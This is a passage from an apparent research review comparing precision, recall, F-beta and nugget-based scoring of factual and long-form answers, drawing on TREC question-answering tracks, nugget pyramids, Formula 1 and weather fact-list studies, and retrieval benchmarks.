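Her solution was to use length, on the assumption that readers prefer the shorter of two definitions that contain the same facts. An answer gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each vital or okay nugget it contains. If it stays within the allowance, its precision is 1. Otherwise:

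Precision = 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length = allowance ÷ length

An answer twice as long as its allowance therefore has a precision of 0.50, whatever the extra text says.

For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", an assessor listed six nuggets. The three vital nuggets were his acting, his accident and his treatment. The three okay nuggets were his autobiography, his campaigning on spinal cord injury and his campaigning on embryo research. One system's answer mentioned two vital nuggets, his acting and his accident, and one okay nugget, his campaigning on spinal cord injury, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. The answer was about 170 characters long, which is within the allowance, so its precision was 1.0 and its F5 was 0.68.

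Two of the answer's five fragments, "the name attraction" and the one about *Rear Window*, matched no nugget. The answer still had perfect precision because its total length was within the allowance. The measure can also be too harsh, since a correct and interesting fact missing from the assessor's list adds to the length but not to the allowance.

### Comparing the rankings

Voorhees published the system rankings, and the correlations in the table follow from them. The F scores use the question authors' nuggets.

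| Ranking | Order, best first | Pairs reversed, out of 28 | Kendall's τ with the question authors' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question authors' grades | F A D E B G C H | – | – |
| F at β = 5 | F A D G E B C H | 2 | 0.86 |
| F at a lower beta | G F D A E C H B | 8 | 0.43 |
| F at another lower beta | G D F A E C H B | 9 | 0.36 |
| Second assessors' grades | F A E G D B H C | 4 | 0.71 |
| Length alone, longest first | B A F E D G C H | 6 | 0.57 |

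At β = 5, the F score agreed more closely with the question authors' grades than the second assessors' grades did. When Voorhees recomputed the F score from the second assessors' nuggets, the ranking stayed the same except that D and G, whose scores were almost equal, changed places.

Lowering β changed the order mainly because the systems wrote answers of very different lengths. System G's answers averaged about 165 characters, so two nuggets were enough for perfect precision. System F's averaged about 936, so they needed more than nine. When β is 5, precision has only 4% of the weight, and F's extra length lowers its score only a little. As β falls, length lowers scores more, and G rises to first place, though the question authors had ranked it sixth.

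System B, which returned complete sentences, had the longest answers, at about 1,237 characters. It ranked last at both lower betas, behind C and H, whose answers averaged 85 and 34 characters. Both sets of assessors had liked C and H least, so for these systems the lower betas penalized length far more than the assessors did.

### How strongly the pilot supports a high beta

With only eight systems, a random ordering would match the question authors' grades as well as the better of the two lower betas did about one time in 11. It would match them as well as β = 5 did less than one time in 1,000, so the agreement at β = 5 is unlikely to be luck. But testing three values of beta can't show that 5 is better than, say, 4 or 10.

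Ranking the systems by length alone also agreed with the assessors' grades better than either lower beta did. Among these eight systems, the ones that wrote more generally found more, which made a light penalty for length look right. None of them padded its answers deliberately, so the pilot could not test how much padding assessors would tolerate. The nearest case is B, which wrote the most but came only fifth or sixth in the grades, so the assessors evidently did not reward length for its own sake.

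A bigger problem is that the assessors counted irrelevant material against organisation, which had little weight in the formula, so their grades will tend to agree with a metric that gives length little weight. The organisation marks also followed the content marks closely, and assessors used different default marks for answers with only one fragment, so the grades contained little independent information about how selective an answer was.

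This weakens one of Voorhees's two reasons for a beta of 5, that the first round emphasized content. That emphasis came from the formula, so it does not show how the assessors themselves would have traded completeness against brevity. Her other reason, that length is a crude measure of precision, does not depend on the grades, but it doesn't support any particular value of beta.

### Long answers at TREC 2003

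TREC used the same method later in 2003 for a full evaluation with 50 questions and 25 teams. The best system, from the research company BBN Technologies, scored 0.555. BBN also submitted a simple baseline so that every team could compare its own score against it.

Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe the baseline in *TREC2003 QA at BBN*. The baseline went through the top 1,000 articles from a search and copied each sentence that mentioned the subject, without checking whether the sentence was informative. It skipped a sentence only if more than 70% of its words had already appeared in the answer, and it stopped at about 4,000 characters. The team set such a high limit because the F score favoured recall.

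The baseline scored 0.49 and beat every submission except BBN's own three. Xu and colleagues suggest that either the field was immature or a beta of 5 favoured recall so strongly that the long answers scored higher than they should have.

Their analysis of their best system supports the second explanation. Its score would have risen from 0.555 to 0.614 with perfect precision on every question, and to 0.797 with perfect recall. The 0.614 figure implies an average recall of about 0.61, so the actual score was already close to recall alone, and shorter answers could have raised it only a little.

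A team from MIT built a more selective system, which scored 0.309. Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, report that its answers averaged 620 characters, compared with 2,059 for BBN's best system. They recalculated the scores at other values of β. At β = 1, the two systems scored almost the same, and MIT's was significantly better than the baseline that had beaten it at β = 5.

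The MIT team had an interest in a lower beta because its own system would gain from one. The reversal is still a serious problem for β = 5, since few readers would want 4,000 characters of unsorted sentences in reply to "Who is Aaron Copland?". Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that there is no "correct" beta. They suggest that a student writing a term paper would probably value recall highly, while someone reading on a handheld computer would prefer precision.

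The evaluation was also too noisy to separate the best system from the baseline. With 50 questions, two scores had to differ by about 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. BBN's best system led the baseline by only about 0.06.

### How much padding a high beta allows

The Reeve example shows how strong the incentive to write more can be. Suppose a second answer contains the same three nuggets as the first, plus the missing vital one, Reeve's treatment. Its recall is 1.0 and its allowance is 400 characters. The table gives the length at which its score falls to that of the 170-character answer.

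| β | Length at which the two answers tie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 600 characters |
| 2 | 1,200 characters |
| 3 | 2,200 characters |
| 5 | 5,400 characters |

At β = 5, the second answer could be more than 30 times as long as the first and still tie with it, because it contains one more fact. If it were any shorter, it would score higher than the first.

Verbosity is the main objection to weighting recall. A reader has to get through the whole answer, and a score that gives precision little weight barely penalizes extra length. Favoring recall can still be reasonable, because the reader may need a fact that a shorter answer would omit. But a high beta needs some other control on length, such as a fixed limit.

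The objection is stronger for legal answers in one way, because a language model that adds claims may add false ones, and the lawyer has to check them all. The TREC systems copied fragments from news articles, so their extra text was mostly irrelevant or repetitive. The objection is also weaker in that DeCE uses a beta of 2, which allows much less padding than a beta of 5, and counts claims instead of characters, so there is no allowance that a system can fill with useless material.

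### From 5 to 3

*Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reports that a beta of 5 turned out to favour recall too heavily. TREC therefore changed beta to 3 in 2004. This raised the weight on precision from 4% to 10%, which still strongly favours recall. The paper cites no experiment that led to 3 in particular.

TREC kept β = 3 in 2005. That year's definition-style questions asked for interesting facts about a subject beyond those covered by earlier questions. Someone at the University of Maryland wrote down what he thought were good nuggets for all 75 questions, and the assessors judged his answers along with the systems'. Voorhees and Dang report in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* that he scored 0.299 and the best system scored 0.248.

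His answers were shorter than those of the best systems. They averaged 0.482 in precision and 0.296 in recall. A lower beta would probably have increased his lead.

The recall figure is surprisingly low. A person choosing interesting facts about a subject included only about 30% of the ones that an assessor considered vital, partly because the person sometimes repeated information from earlier questions, which the rules excluded. Voorhees and Dang also suggest that people differ in what they find interesting. If so, the recall score, which had 90% of the weight, depended heavily on one assessor's opinion.

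### Errors in measuring recall

Plain marking errors also affected recall. In 2003 the MIT team submitted the same definition answers three times and scored 0.309, 0.282 and 0.282. On the question "Who is Alger Hiss?", one copy scored 0.671 and the other two scored zero. Hildebrandt and colleagues counted 48 nuggets that were clearly present in the three copies but that the assessors marked inconsistently. They were judging their own answers, but the score differences between identical copies don't depend on their opinion.

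Other cases depended on interpretation. An assessor listed "Harlem civil rights leader" as a nugget for Al Sharpton and did not accept "New York civil rights activist" as a match. Wrongly rejecting a match like this lowers measured recall, and a higher beta makes the score more sensitive to the error.

Marking seems to have become more consistent in 2004. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* lists 13 pairs of identical submissions, whose average scores differed by at most 0.012. In 2003 the largest such difference was 0.043.

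### Few vital nuggets and many zero scores

An answer with no vital nuggets has a recall of zero, so its F score is zero too, however many okay nuggets it contains. At TREC 2004, the median score across all submissions was zero on 41 of the 64 definition-style questions.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, trace this partly to questions with very few vital nuggets. For the F16 fighter aircraft, a subject in 2005, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. A system that missed that date scored zero, even if it described the aircraft well. With so few vital nuggets, a lucky fragment or an assessor's mistake can decide the score.

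The table shows how common this was, along with the effect of a remedy described below.

| Year | Questions | With one or two vital nuggets | Median score of zero | Median of zero with ten assessors' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 50 | 13 | 22 | 17 |
| 2004 | 64 | 17 | 41 | 23 |
| 2005 | 75 | 21 | 44 | 27 |

A shortage of vital nuggets can't fully explain the zero medians; the systems of the time were also often poor. In 2004, at least 24 of the 41 questions with a zero median had three or more vital nuggets, and at least half of the submissions found none of them on each of those questions.

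A question on which most systems score zero can't distinguish among those systems. Changing beta doesn't help, because a recall of zero gives an F score of zero at every beta that TREC used. Voorhees suggested averaging each system's scores over a series of questions about one subject, including short factual questions. Only four series in 2004 had a median score of zero. In *Using Question Series To Evaluate Question Answering System Effectiveness* (2005), she argues that a series is large enough to avoid such lopsided scores but small enough to represent one user's session. Averaging over a series makes systems easier to compare, but the definition scores still depend on which nuggets the assessor called vital.

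Those labels were often debatable. For the company Bausch & Lomb, the assessor marked "in 50 countries" as vital but the location of its headquarters as okay. Hildebrandt and colleagues thought the headquarters mattered more.

Lin and Demner-Fushman tested how much the "vital" and "okay" labels affected the results by randomly reassigning them 1,000 times, taking account of how many nuggets of each kind a question had. Of the two best submissions in 2004, one came first in 511 trials and the other in 463, so their official order depended on the labels. For the 2003 submissions, the average Kendall's τ between the official ranking and the random ones was 0.81 at β = 5 and 0.82 at β = 3, so lowering β barely reduced the ranking's dependence on one assessor's labels.

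### Nugget pyramids

The remedy that Lin and Demner-Fushman propose is to ask several people which nuggets are vital. They recruited nine assessors, a mix of graduate students and volunteers from the research community, and added the labels of the original TREC assessors to make ten sets. A nugget's weight is the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Recall then becomes a weighted share:

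Recall = total weight of the nuggets in the answer ÷ total weight of all the nuggets

They call the result a nugget pyramid, after a similar method for scoring summaries. Precision still depends on length, with the same allowance for every nugget.

For AARP, the American organisation for older people, the original assessor had marked four of nine nuggets as vital. The same four got the highest new weights, with 1.0 for "largest seniors organization" and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the other three. The remaining five got between 0 and 0.2, and the total for all nine was 3.9. An answer that mentions only AARP's volunteers (0.2) and its spending on research and education (0.1) would have a recall of zero under the old method and 0.3 ÷ 3.9, or 0.08, with the pyramid. That is still very low, but higher than the recall of an answer with nothing useful in it.

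Over the three years, the number of questions with a median of zero fell from 107 to 67, with the biggest drop in 2004. Lin and Demner-Fushman attribute the remaining zeros to the state of the art.

The pyramid's system rankings also agreed more closely with individual assessors' rankings. The average τ between rankings based on the official labels and those based on each new assessor's labels was 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year. For the pyramid's rankings, it was 0.93 to 0.94. Part of this improvement is automatic, because each assessor's labels made up a tenth of the pyramid. Agreement improved significantly with a second assessor but not with further ones, though these did reduce the number of zeros. Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five assessors.

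This makes recall more reliable, which supports giving it weight, but it also creates a new incentive for long answers. Under the old method, an okay nugget extended the length allowance without raising recall. Now it usually raises recall slightly too, so a system gains from including minor facts.

Pyramids also can't add missing facts to the list. The new assessors only labelled nuggets that were already on it, and those came from the original assessor's research and the systems' answers. Any vital fact that nobody had found was still missing, as were some facts that systems had found. The list for "What are fractals?" left out that simple formulas can describe them, which Hildebrandt and colleagues consider one of their most important characteristics. An answer that included this fact got no recall for it and no extra allowance.

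## Controlled tests: complete fact lists and a range of beta values

A list of facts about fractals will always leave something out. Santillana's *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* uses Formula 1 because a race's timing data record every pit stop. A program can extract every fact of certain kinds from the data, so recall and precision can both be measured against the same complete list.

### Texts about races and weather

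Santillana wrote rules to identify tactical decisions in public timing data for 157 races from 2018 to 2026. These include undercuts, where a driver changes tyres before a rival to gain time on fresh ones, and overcuts, where the driver changes later. For each undercut or overcut, the fact list contains both drivers' pit laps, the type of move, whether it worked and the time gained. For a driver's tyre strategy, it contains the number of stops, pit laps, tyre changes and finishing position.

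Six language models received the data on a decision and a neutral request to explain the decision from those data alone, in English, Spanish or Portuguese. The test sample had 207 cases. Another language model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the data. The listed facts were the criteria for recall.

The second domain was weather. Five of the models wrote forecasts from records published by NOAA, the US weather agency, with 150 records per language. Each record gives the temperature, wind, chance of precipitation and state of the sky.

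Each cell in the two tables gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

| Formula 1 | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 / 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 / 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.46 / 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 / 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.89 / 0.51 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 / 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.48 / 0.62 |
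| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 / 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.49 / 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.50 / 0.63 |

| Weather | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.48 / 0.63 | 0.98 / 0.50 / 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 / 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.50 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 / 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.52 / 0.67 |
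| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.93 / 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.41 / 0.54 |

On the Formula 1 texts, precision and F1 ranked 22 of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders, 10 of them in Portuguese. Santillana's main example is Grok, which had the highest precision in Portuguese and the lowest F1, but it led GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 in precision and trailed Gemini by only 0.009 in F1. Claude is a better example because in Spanish and Portuguese it clearly had the lowest precision of the six models but still had the highest F1.

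For weather, DeepSeek was the least precise model in every language. It had the highest F1 in English and Spanish but the lowest in Portuguese, where its recall was also the lowest. Santillana found the effect milder here and suggests this is because a short weather record leaves less to omit.

These disagreements can't come from an incomplete reference, so recall is needed even when precision is measured against a complete one. But the results don't help choose between F1 and F2. Moving from F1 to F2 would reverse only one of the 45 Formula 1 pairs, with DeepSeek overtaking Claude in English. Recall ranged from 0.42 to 0.84 and precision only from 0.80 to 0.90, so ranking by F1 already gave almost the same order as ranking by recall. The study also has no data on which texts readers preferred, so it can't show how much an omission should count.

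The fact lists are complete only for the kinds of fact that the rules cover. One model, explaining how a driver had held off a rival, named Verstappen as the teammate he was protecting and said the move had caused a swing in the title fight. Neither point was in the data, but the text still got perfect precision because the extractor extracted only claims of the listed kinds.

Extraction was also less stable than the two-decimal scores suggest. Gemini's English precision is 0.82 in the main results and 0.90 in a separate check of the extractors, a difference large enough to move it from fourth place to first. However, a second extractor, from a different company, ranked the systems in the same order. A content filter also blocked about a third of the English cases for Grok and DeepSeek, so their English scores come from a smaller sample than the other models'.

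### How omission raises precision

Precision is the fraction of a model's claims that are correct. Leaving out a claim therefore raises expected precision if that claim is less likely to be correct than the others are on average, even if it is probably true.

Suppose the list has ten facts and a model can make one claim about each. The model has a 95% chance of being right on four of them, 80% on three and 50% on the last three. The table gives the expected scores if it makes only the claims it is most likely to get right.

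| Claims made | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surest four | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Surest seven | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All ten | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Precision is highest for the shortest text, and both F scores are highest for the longest. When each claim corresponds to one listed fact, another claim raises the expected score if:

Chance that the claim is right > F-beta ÷ (1 + β²)

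At β = 0 the threshold is the text's current precision, so a careful model does best by stopping early. For the seven-claim text, the threshold is 0.89 under precision, 0.36 under F1 and 0.13 under F2, so F2 would reward a guess with a one-in-seven chance of being right. This incentive would be dangerous in legal advice, and a complete reference doesn't remove it.

Training can produce the opposite behaviour. The FAITH-trained model, which answered most questions in a word or so, had the highest precision of the six models that Amatya and colleagues tested on biographies, at 0.37 against 0.35 for the untrained model. But it made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model, and its recall was 0.02, compared with 0.47.

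Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report a less extreme case in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They sampled ten answers to each training question and fine-tuned a model on the most precise one. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The researchers point out that more accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. A model trained on such answers can learn to write shorter answers as well as more accurate ones.

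Rewarding precision does not always make answers shorter. When the same team used reinforcement learning to reward precision directly, precision rose to 70% and the number of supported facts increased to 30 per answer. But a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and the researchers suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. Their reward also encouraged the model to write more, because it divided supported claims by total claims plus one, so a single correct claim earned 0.50 and nine correct claims earned 0.90. Unlike a simple count of supported facts, recall against a list of required facts would not reward irrelevant additions.

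The two rankings also conflict without complete records. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions that call for long answers, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest precision of the models tested but the highest recall and F1.

### Asking the models to be complete

The models might have had low recall only because they weren't asked for complete answers. Santillana tested this in English by prompting five of the models to state every fact the data supported.

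| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, complete prompt | Precision, neutral prompt | Precision, complete prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that the prompt did not cause the low recall and writes that the extra length reduced precision. The figures do not support the claim about precision, which rose for four models and stayed the same for Grok.

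The fall in recall is suspicious, because it is hard to see why asking for every fact would cut Grok's coverage by two thirds. Santillana mentions that in some runs, failed claim extractions were counted as empty texts, which lowered recall for the later items in a batch until a rescoring fixed it. A similar fault could lower recall and leave precision almost unchanged, as happened here. Recall under the new prompt also falls steadily in the order the paper lists the models. This may be a coincidence, but the test is too doubtful to show that models can't give more complete answers when asked.

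Santillana's fine-tuned models are better evidence about the trade-off. After training on template explanations that stated the key facts, four small models had a precision of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.97 in English. They made 5.6 claims per text, compared with Grok's 8.9. A model can therefore achieve high recall in short texts if it has learned which facts are on the list. The templates made those facts unusually easy to learn, and a lawyer's question doesn't come with a similar pattern showing which facts to include.

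### Varying beta for sets of passages

The second experiment compares a range of betas with a fixed measure of quality, which the legal study did not do. In *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, Song and Lee (2026) studied questions that need several pieces of evidence. For instance, to say where a film's director was born, a system may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace.

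Song and Lee used three public datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which mark the passages that each question requires. They set aside 500 training questions from each dataset to choose their system's settings. A retrieval system selected passages, and the language model Qwen3-8B answered from them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Song and Lee then computed Spearman's ρ between each retrieval score and the share of correct answers, across the retrieval settings they tried.

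| Score for the retrieved passages | Spearman's ρ with correct answers |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.091 |
| F1 | 0.260 |
| F2 | 0.451 |
| F3 | 0.553 |
| F4 | 0.654 |
| F5 | 0.705 |
| F6 | 0.699 |
| Recall | 0.693 |
| Perfect Recall | 0.761 |

The correlation rises steeply up to F5 and then hardly changes. F5 has the highest correlation of the F scores, but it beats plain recall by only 0.012, and Song and Lee report neither the number of settings nor a margin of error. The results support a high beta for this task much better than they support 5 in particular. Song and Lee also don't say whether they pooled the three datasets. If they did, part of each correlation may come from some datasets being harder than others.

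Precision has an unusual meaning in this test because the number of passages returned limits it. If a question needs two passages and the system returns five, precision cannot exceed 0.40, even if both needed passages are among them. Low precision may therefore mean only that the system returned many passages.

Perfect Recall, the best predictor, is the share of questions for which the system retrieved every required passage. Suppose two systems are tested on the same two questions, and each question requires two passages. The first system finds one passage for each question, while the second finds both passages for one question and none for the other. Both have an average recall of 0.50, but the first has a Perfect Recall of zero and the second has 0.50, because only the second found all the evidence for a question. Song and Lee used Perfect Recall, not F5, to choose their settings.

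When training their system, they still ranked sets of passages by recall first and used precision only to break ties, so a complete set with one surplus passage ranked above any incomplete set. They argued that a missing passage can break the chain of reasoning, while the model can often tolerate some extra text.

### When surplus passages do harm

Models differ in how much surplus text they tolerate. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, mixed required and surplus passages in controlled proportions. The table shows answer quality on HotpotQA questions, measured as an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer.

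| Model | No passages | All passages, required and surplus | Required passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Irrelevant material made GPT-4o-mini's answers only slightly worse, even though just 6.5% of the material was relevant. Mistral did worse with all the passages than with none. Recall was the best single predictor of answer quality for GPT-4o-mini, and F1 was the best for Mistral. The right beta for the same passages therefore depends on which person or model reads them.

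*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence with questions about the essays of five Chinese writers. In the main test, the correlation with answer correctness was 0.96 for recall of the evidence and −0.39 for precision. The precision figure comes from about 15 points, too few to distinguish it from zero. Two comparisons of the same two systems, at nearly equal recall, are more informative. On questions that needed one document, the system with 1% precision scored 79 for correctness and the system with 16% precision scored 73. On questions that needed three or more documents, with a different model writing the answers, the more precise system led by 68 to 57.

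The effect of extra passages also depends on what they contain. *The Distracting Effect*, a 2025 paper, supports earlier evidence that distracting passages make answers worse but random ones do not. In *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) found that extra passages lowered the quality of answers based on abstracts of scientific papers but did little harm when the texts were simple sentences. They tried 702 weights for precision and recall, far more than Song and Lee, but published only the best correlation for each measure, not the weight that produced it.

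All these studies score material that a model reads before it answers. The model can ignore a surplus passage, and the person who asked the question never sees it. A false statement in a legal answer reaches the lawyer, and may reach the client if the lawyer misses it. A question may also be unanswerable without a required passage, whereas an answer that satisfies three of four criteria may still be useful. Both differences suggest a lower beta for written answers than for retrieved passages, so Song and Lee's F5 should not be used for written answers.

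Their method does carry over, with lawyers' overall grades as the fixed measure of quality. Researchers could also test the equivalent of Perfect Recall, the share of answers that satisfy every criterion. This measure would suit questions such as the one about antitrust filings, where missing one duty can make otherwise good advice unsafe.

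## Benchmark practice: other ways to balance coverage and error

A high beta reduces the penalty for every claim the judge model rejects, whether valid or invented. Several recent benchmarks balance coverage and error in other ways, and some treat these two kinds of rejected claim differently.

### Counting supported facts up to a quota

Without a gold answer, an evaluator has no list of required facts from which to compute recall. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, use a substitute that they credit to Wei and colleagues (2024). They set a quota of K facts and measure how much of it the answer fills:

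Recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K. Claims are checked against an outside source, such as Wikipedia or web search results, so a correct claim won't be rejected just because the gold answer is incomplete. It can still be rejected if the search fails or the judge model makes a mistake, as in the VeriScore audit.

The choice of K can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long one makes 40, 28 of them supported.

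| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| F1@10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| F1@32 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The long answer scores higher once K reaches 12. Marinescu and colleagues used a K of 32 for biographies and 22 for questions from a history forum, which is close to the number of claims in a typical answer of each kind (31 and 22). If an answer makes exactly K claims, its recall at K and its F1@K both equal its precision. For answers of typical length, F1@K therefore provides almost no information beyond precision.

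*Beyond Precision* criticises quotas based on what models usually write, because the number of facts a reader needs depends on the question and the level of detail requested. A quota also ignores which facts an answer contains, so nine trivial facts about antitrust law count as much as nine filing duties. The quota's advantage over a high beta is that recall stops rising at K true facts, so a system gains little by adding more.

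A complete list of input facts removes the need to guess K. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gives models such a list with each task. In one example, the model must write a customer-support message from six claims about a defective device. In the "full" version of the task, the message must include all six claims and no others, and the score is F1. In the "partial" version, the model chooses the relevant claims, and the score is precision alone.

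The lists for full tasks averaged 12.5 claims for simple explanations and 50.5 for one set of biographies, so no single quota would have suited both. Existing models included every claim and added no others in at most 30% of their outputs.

The partial version has the usual weakness of precision, since a message with one safe claim gets a perfect score. He et al. suggest checking separately whether the output follows the instruction. The full version is better suited to rewriting than to legal research, because a lawyer who already had the complete list of facts would not need to ask.

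### Nugget recall with a word limit

The TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for documents and then write an answer, scored the content of answers by recall alone. Its main measure uses only vital nuggets, the facts that a good answer must contain:

Score = vital nuggets that the answer fully supports ÷ all vital nuggets

Answers could not exceed 400 words. This limit partly serves the same purpose as the length penalty in the definition questions, because a system that pads its answer runs out of room for nuggets.

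*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could replace the human assessors. The model drafted nuggets from relevant passages, labelled them vital or okay, kept at most 20 per question and marked the answers against them. For comparison, assessors marked answers from 45 submissions by hand on 56 questions. They edited the model's draft nuggets for 36 of these questions and wrote their own for the other 20.

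The automatic ranking of the submissions had a Kendall's τ of 0.887 with the human ranking when the assessors edited drafts, and 0.727 when they wrote their own nuggets. Ignoring ties, the two rankings ordered about 6% of the pairs differently in the first case and 14% in the second. Some of the difference comes from the smaller number of questions in the second case, since τ was 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions with edited drafts. The rest may be because the assessors stayed close to the model's drafts. If so, the 0.887 partly measures GPT-4o's agreement with itself.

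Agreement on single questions was much weaker. With edited drafts, the average τ within a question was 0.490, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs of answers differently. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o marked answers against the assessors' edited nuggets instead of its own. Assessors took about an hour per question to edit nuggets and about two and a half hours to write them from scratch. That time is probably worthwhile if the benchmark will be used to explain why a particular answer failed, but the fully automatic version is good enough to rank systems over many questions.

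GPT-4o also graded more strictly than the assessors. On the edited nuggets, it found full support 27% of the time, compared with 36% for the assessors, and it gave many more "partial" marks, which count as zero in the main score.

F-beta gives precision less weight as beta grows, and the nugget score is the limit it approaches, where precision has no weight. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) states that the nugget score does not consider hallucinations. The track assessed separately whether the cited documents supported the answers. An invented precedent in a legal answer could lower the nugget score only by taking up words that could have covered a nugget, so a benchmark that reports nugget recall also needs to measure false claims.

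### Weighting and structuring the required facts

*Beyond Precision* refines recall by giving each reference fact a weight. A language model rates the fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and their sum is the fact's importance. Then:

Weighted recall = importance of the covered facts ÷ importance of all the facts

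Suppose three facts have importance weights of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.75. An answer that covers only the first has a weighted recall of 0.57, compared with 0.33 if all three count equally. Nugget pyramids work similarly, but their weights come from assessors' votes.

Six models covered the most important facts more reliably than the full set of facts. According to the paper's abstract, current models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but the results are more mixed. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The discussion also lists GPT-4o-mini as having the lowest precision on LongFact, but in the results table it had the highest, at 38.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest precision in the table (28.6%) and the highest recall (44.4%). It made about eight claims per reference fact, compared with four or five for the others.

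No model exceeded 14.1% precision on biographies. These low figures probably reflect thin evidence as well as errors, since most failed claims lacked support and far fewer contradicted the evidence. Importance weights don't address this, because they affect only recall. The paper also has no human ratings, so it can't show whether its weights match what readers consider important.

A weighted list still requires particular facts, even when several alternatives would do. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta. GAMUT has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view. Each question has about 15 checks, in three tiers of importance.

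For a question about dishes that use a certain ingredient, the experts might list seven dishes. An answer passes one top-tier check if it names at least two of them, and seven lower-tier checks each give credit for one of the dishes. An answer loses no credit for naming a valid eighth dish. Other checks test whether the answer puts the steps of a process in the right order. By the researchers' count, 98% of the questions need some structure beyond separate facts, and 86% have a list from which an answer can include any sufficient selection.

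This handles an incomplete reference better than an ordinary checklist does, but an answer that names two valid dishes still fails the top-tier check if neither is on the list. The DeCE reviewers' wording avoids this problem by accepting any other case that establishes the same principle, but the judge model must then recognise a valid case.

GAMUT also penalises contradictions more than omissions. Within each tier:

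Score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The three tiers then contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the final score. An answer that meets seven of ten checks in a tier and omits three scores 0.70 for that tier. If it contradicts one of the three instead of omitting it, the tier score falls to 0.45.

The penalty for contradictions changes which model leads. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1% of all the checks and contradicted 5.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 met 45.3% and contradicted 2.6%. If all the checks were pooled and contradictions scored zero, as omissions do, Gemini would lead by 58 to 52. With the penalty, Claude leads by 46 to 43. Claude also has the higher official score, 53.1% against 51.8%.

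Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. It omitted 29.2% of the required points and contradicted 4.1%. Every other model also omitted more points than it contradicted. Scores rose by 7 to 22 points when the question named the object, so some omissions came from failing to recognise it.

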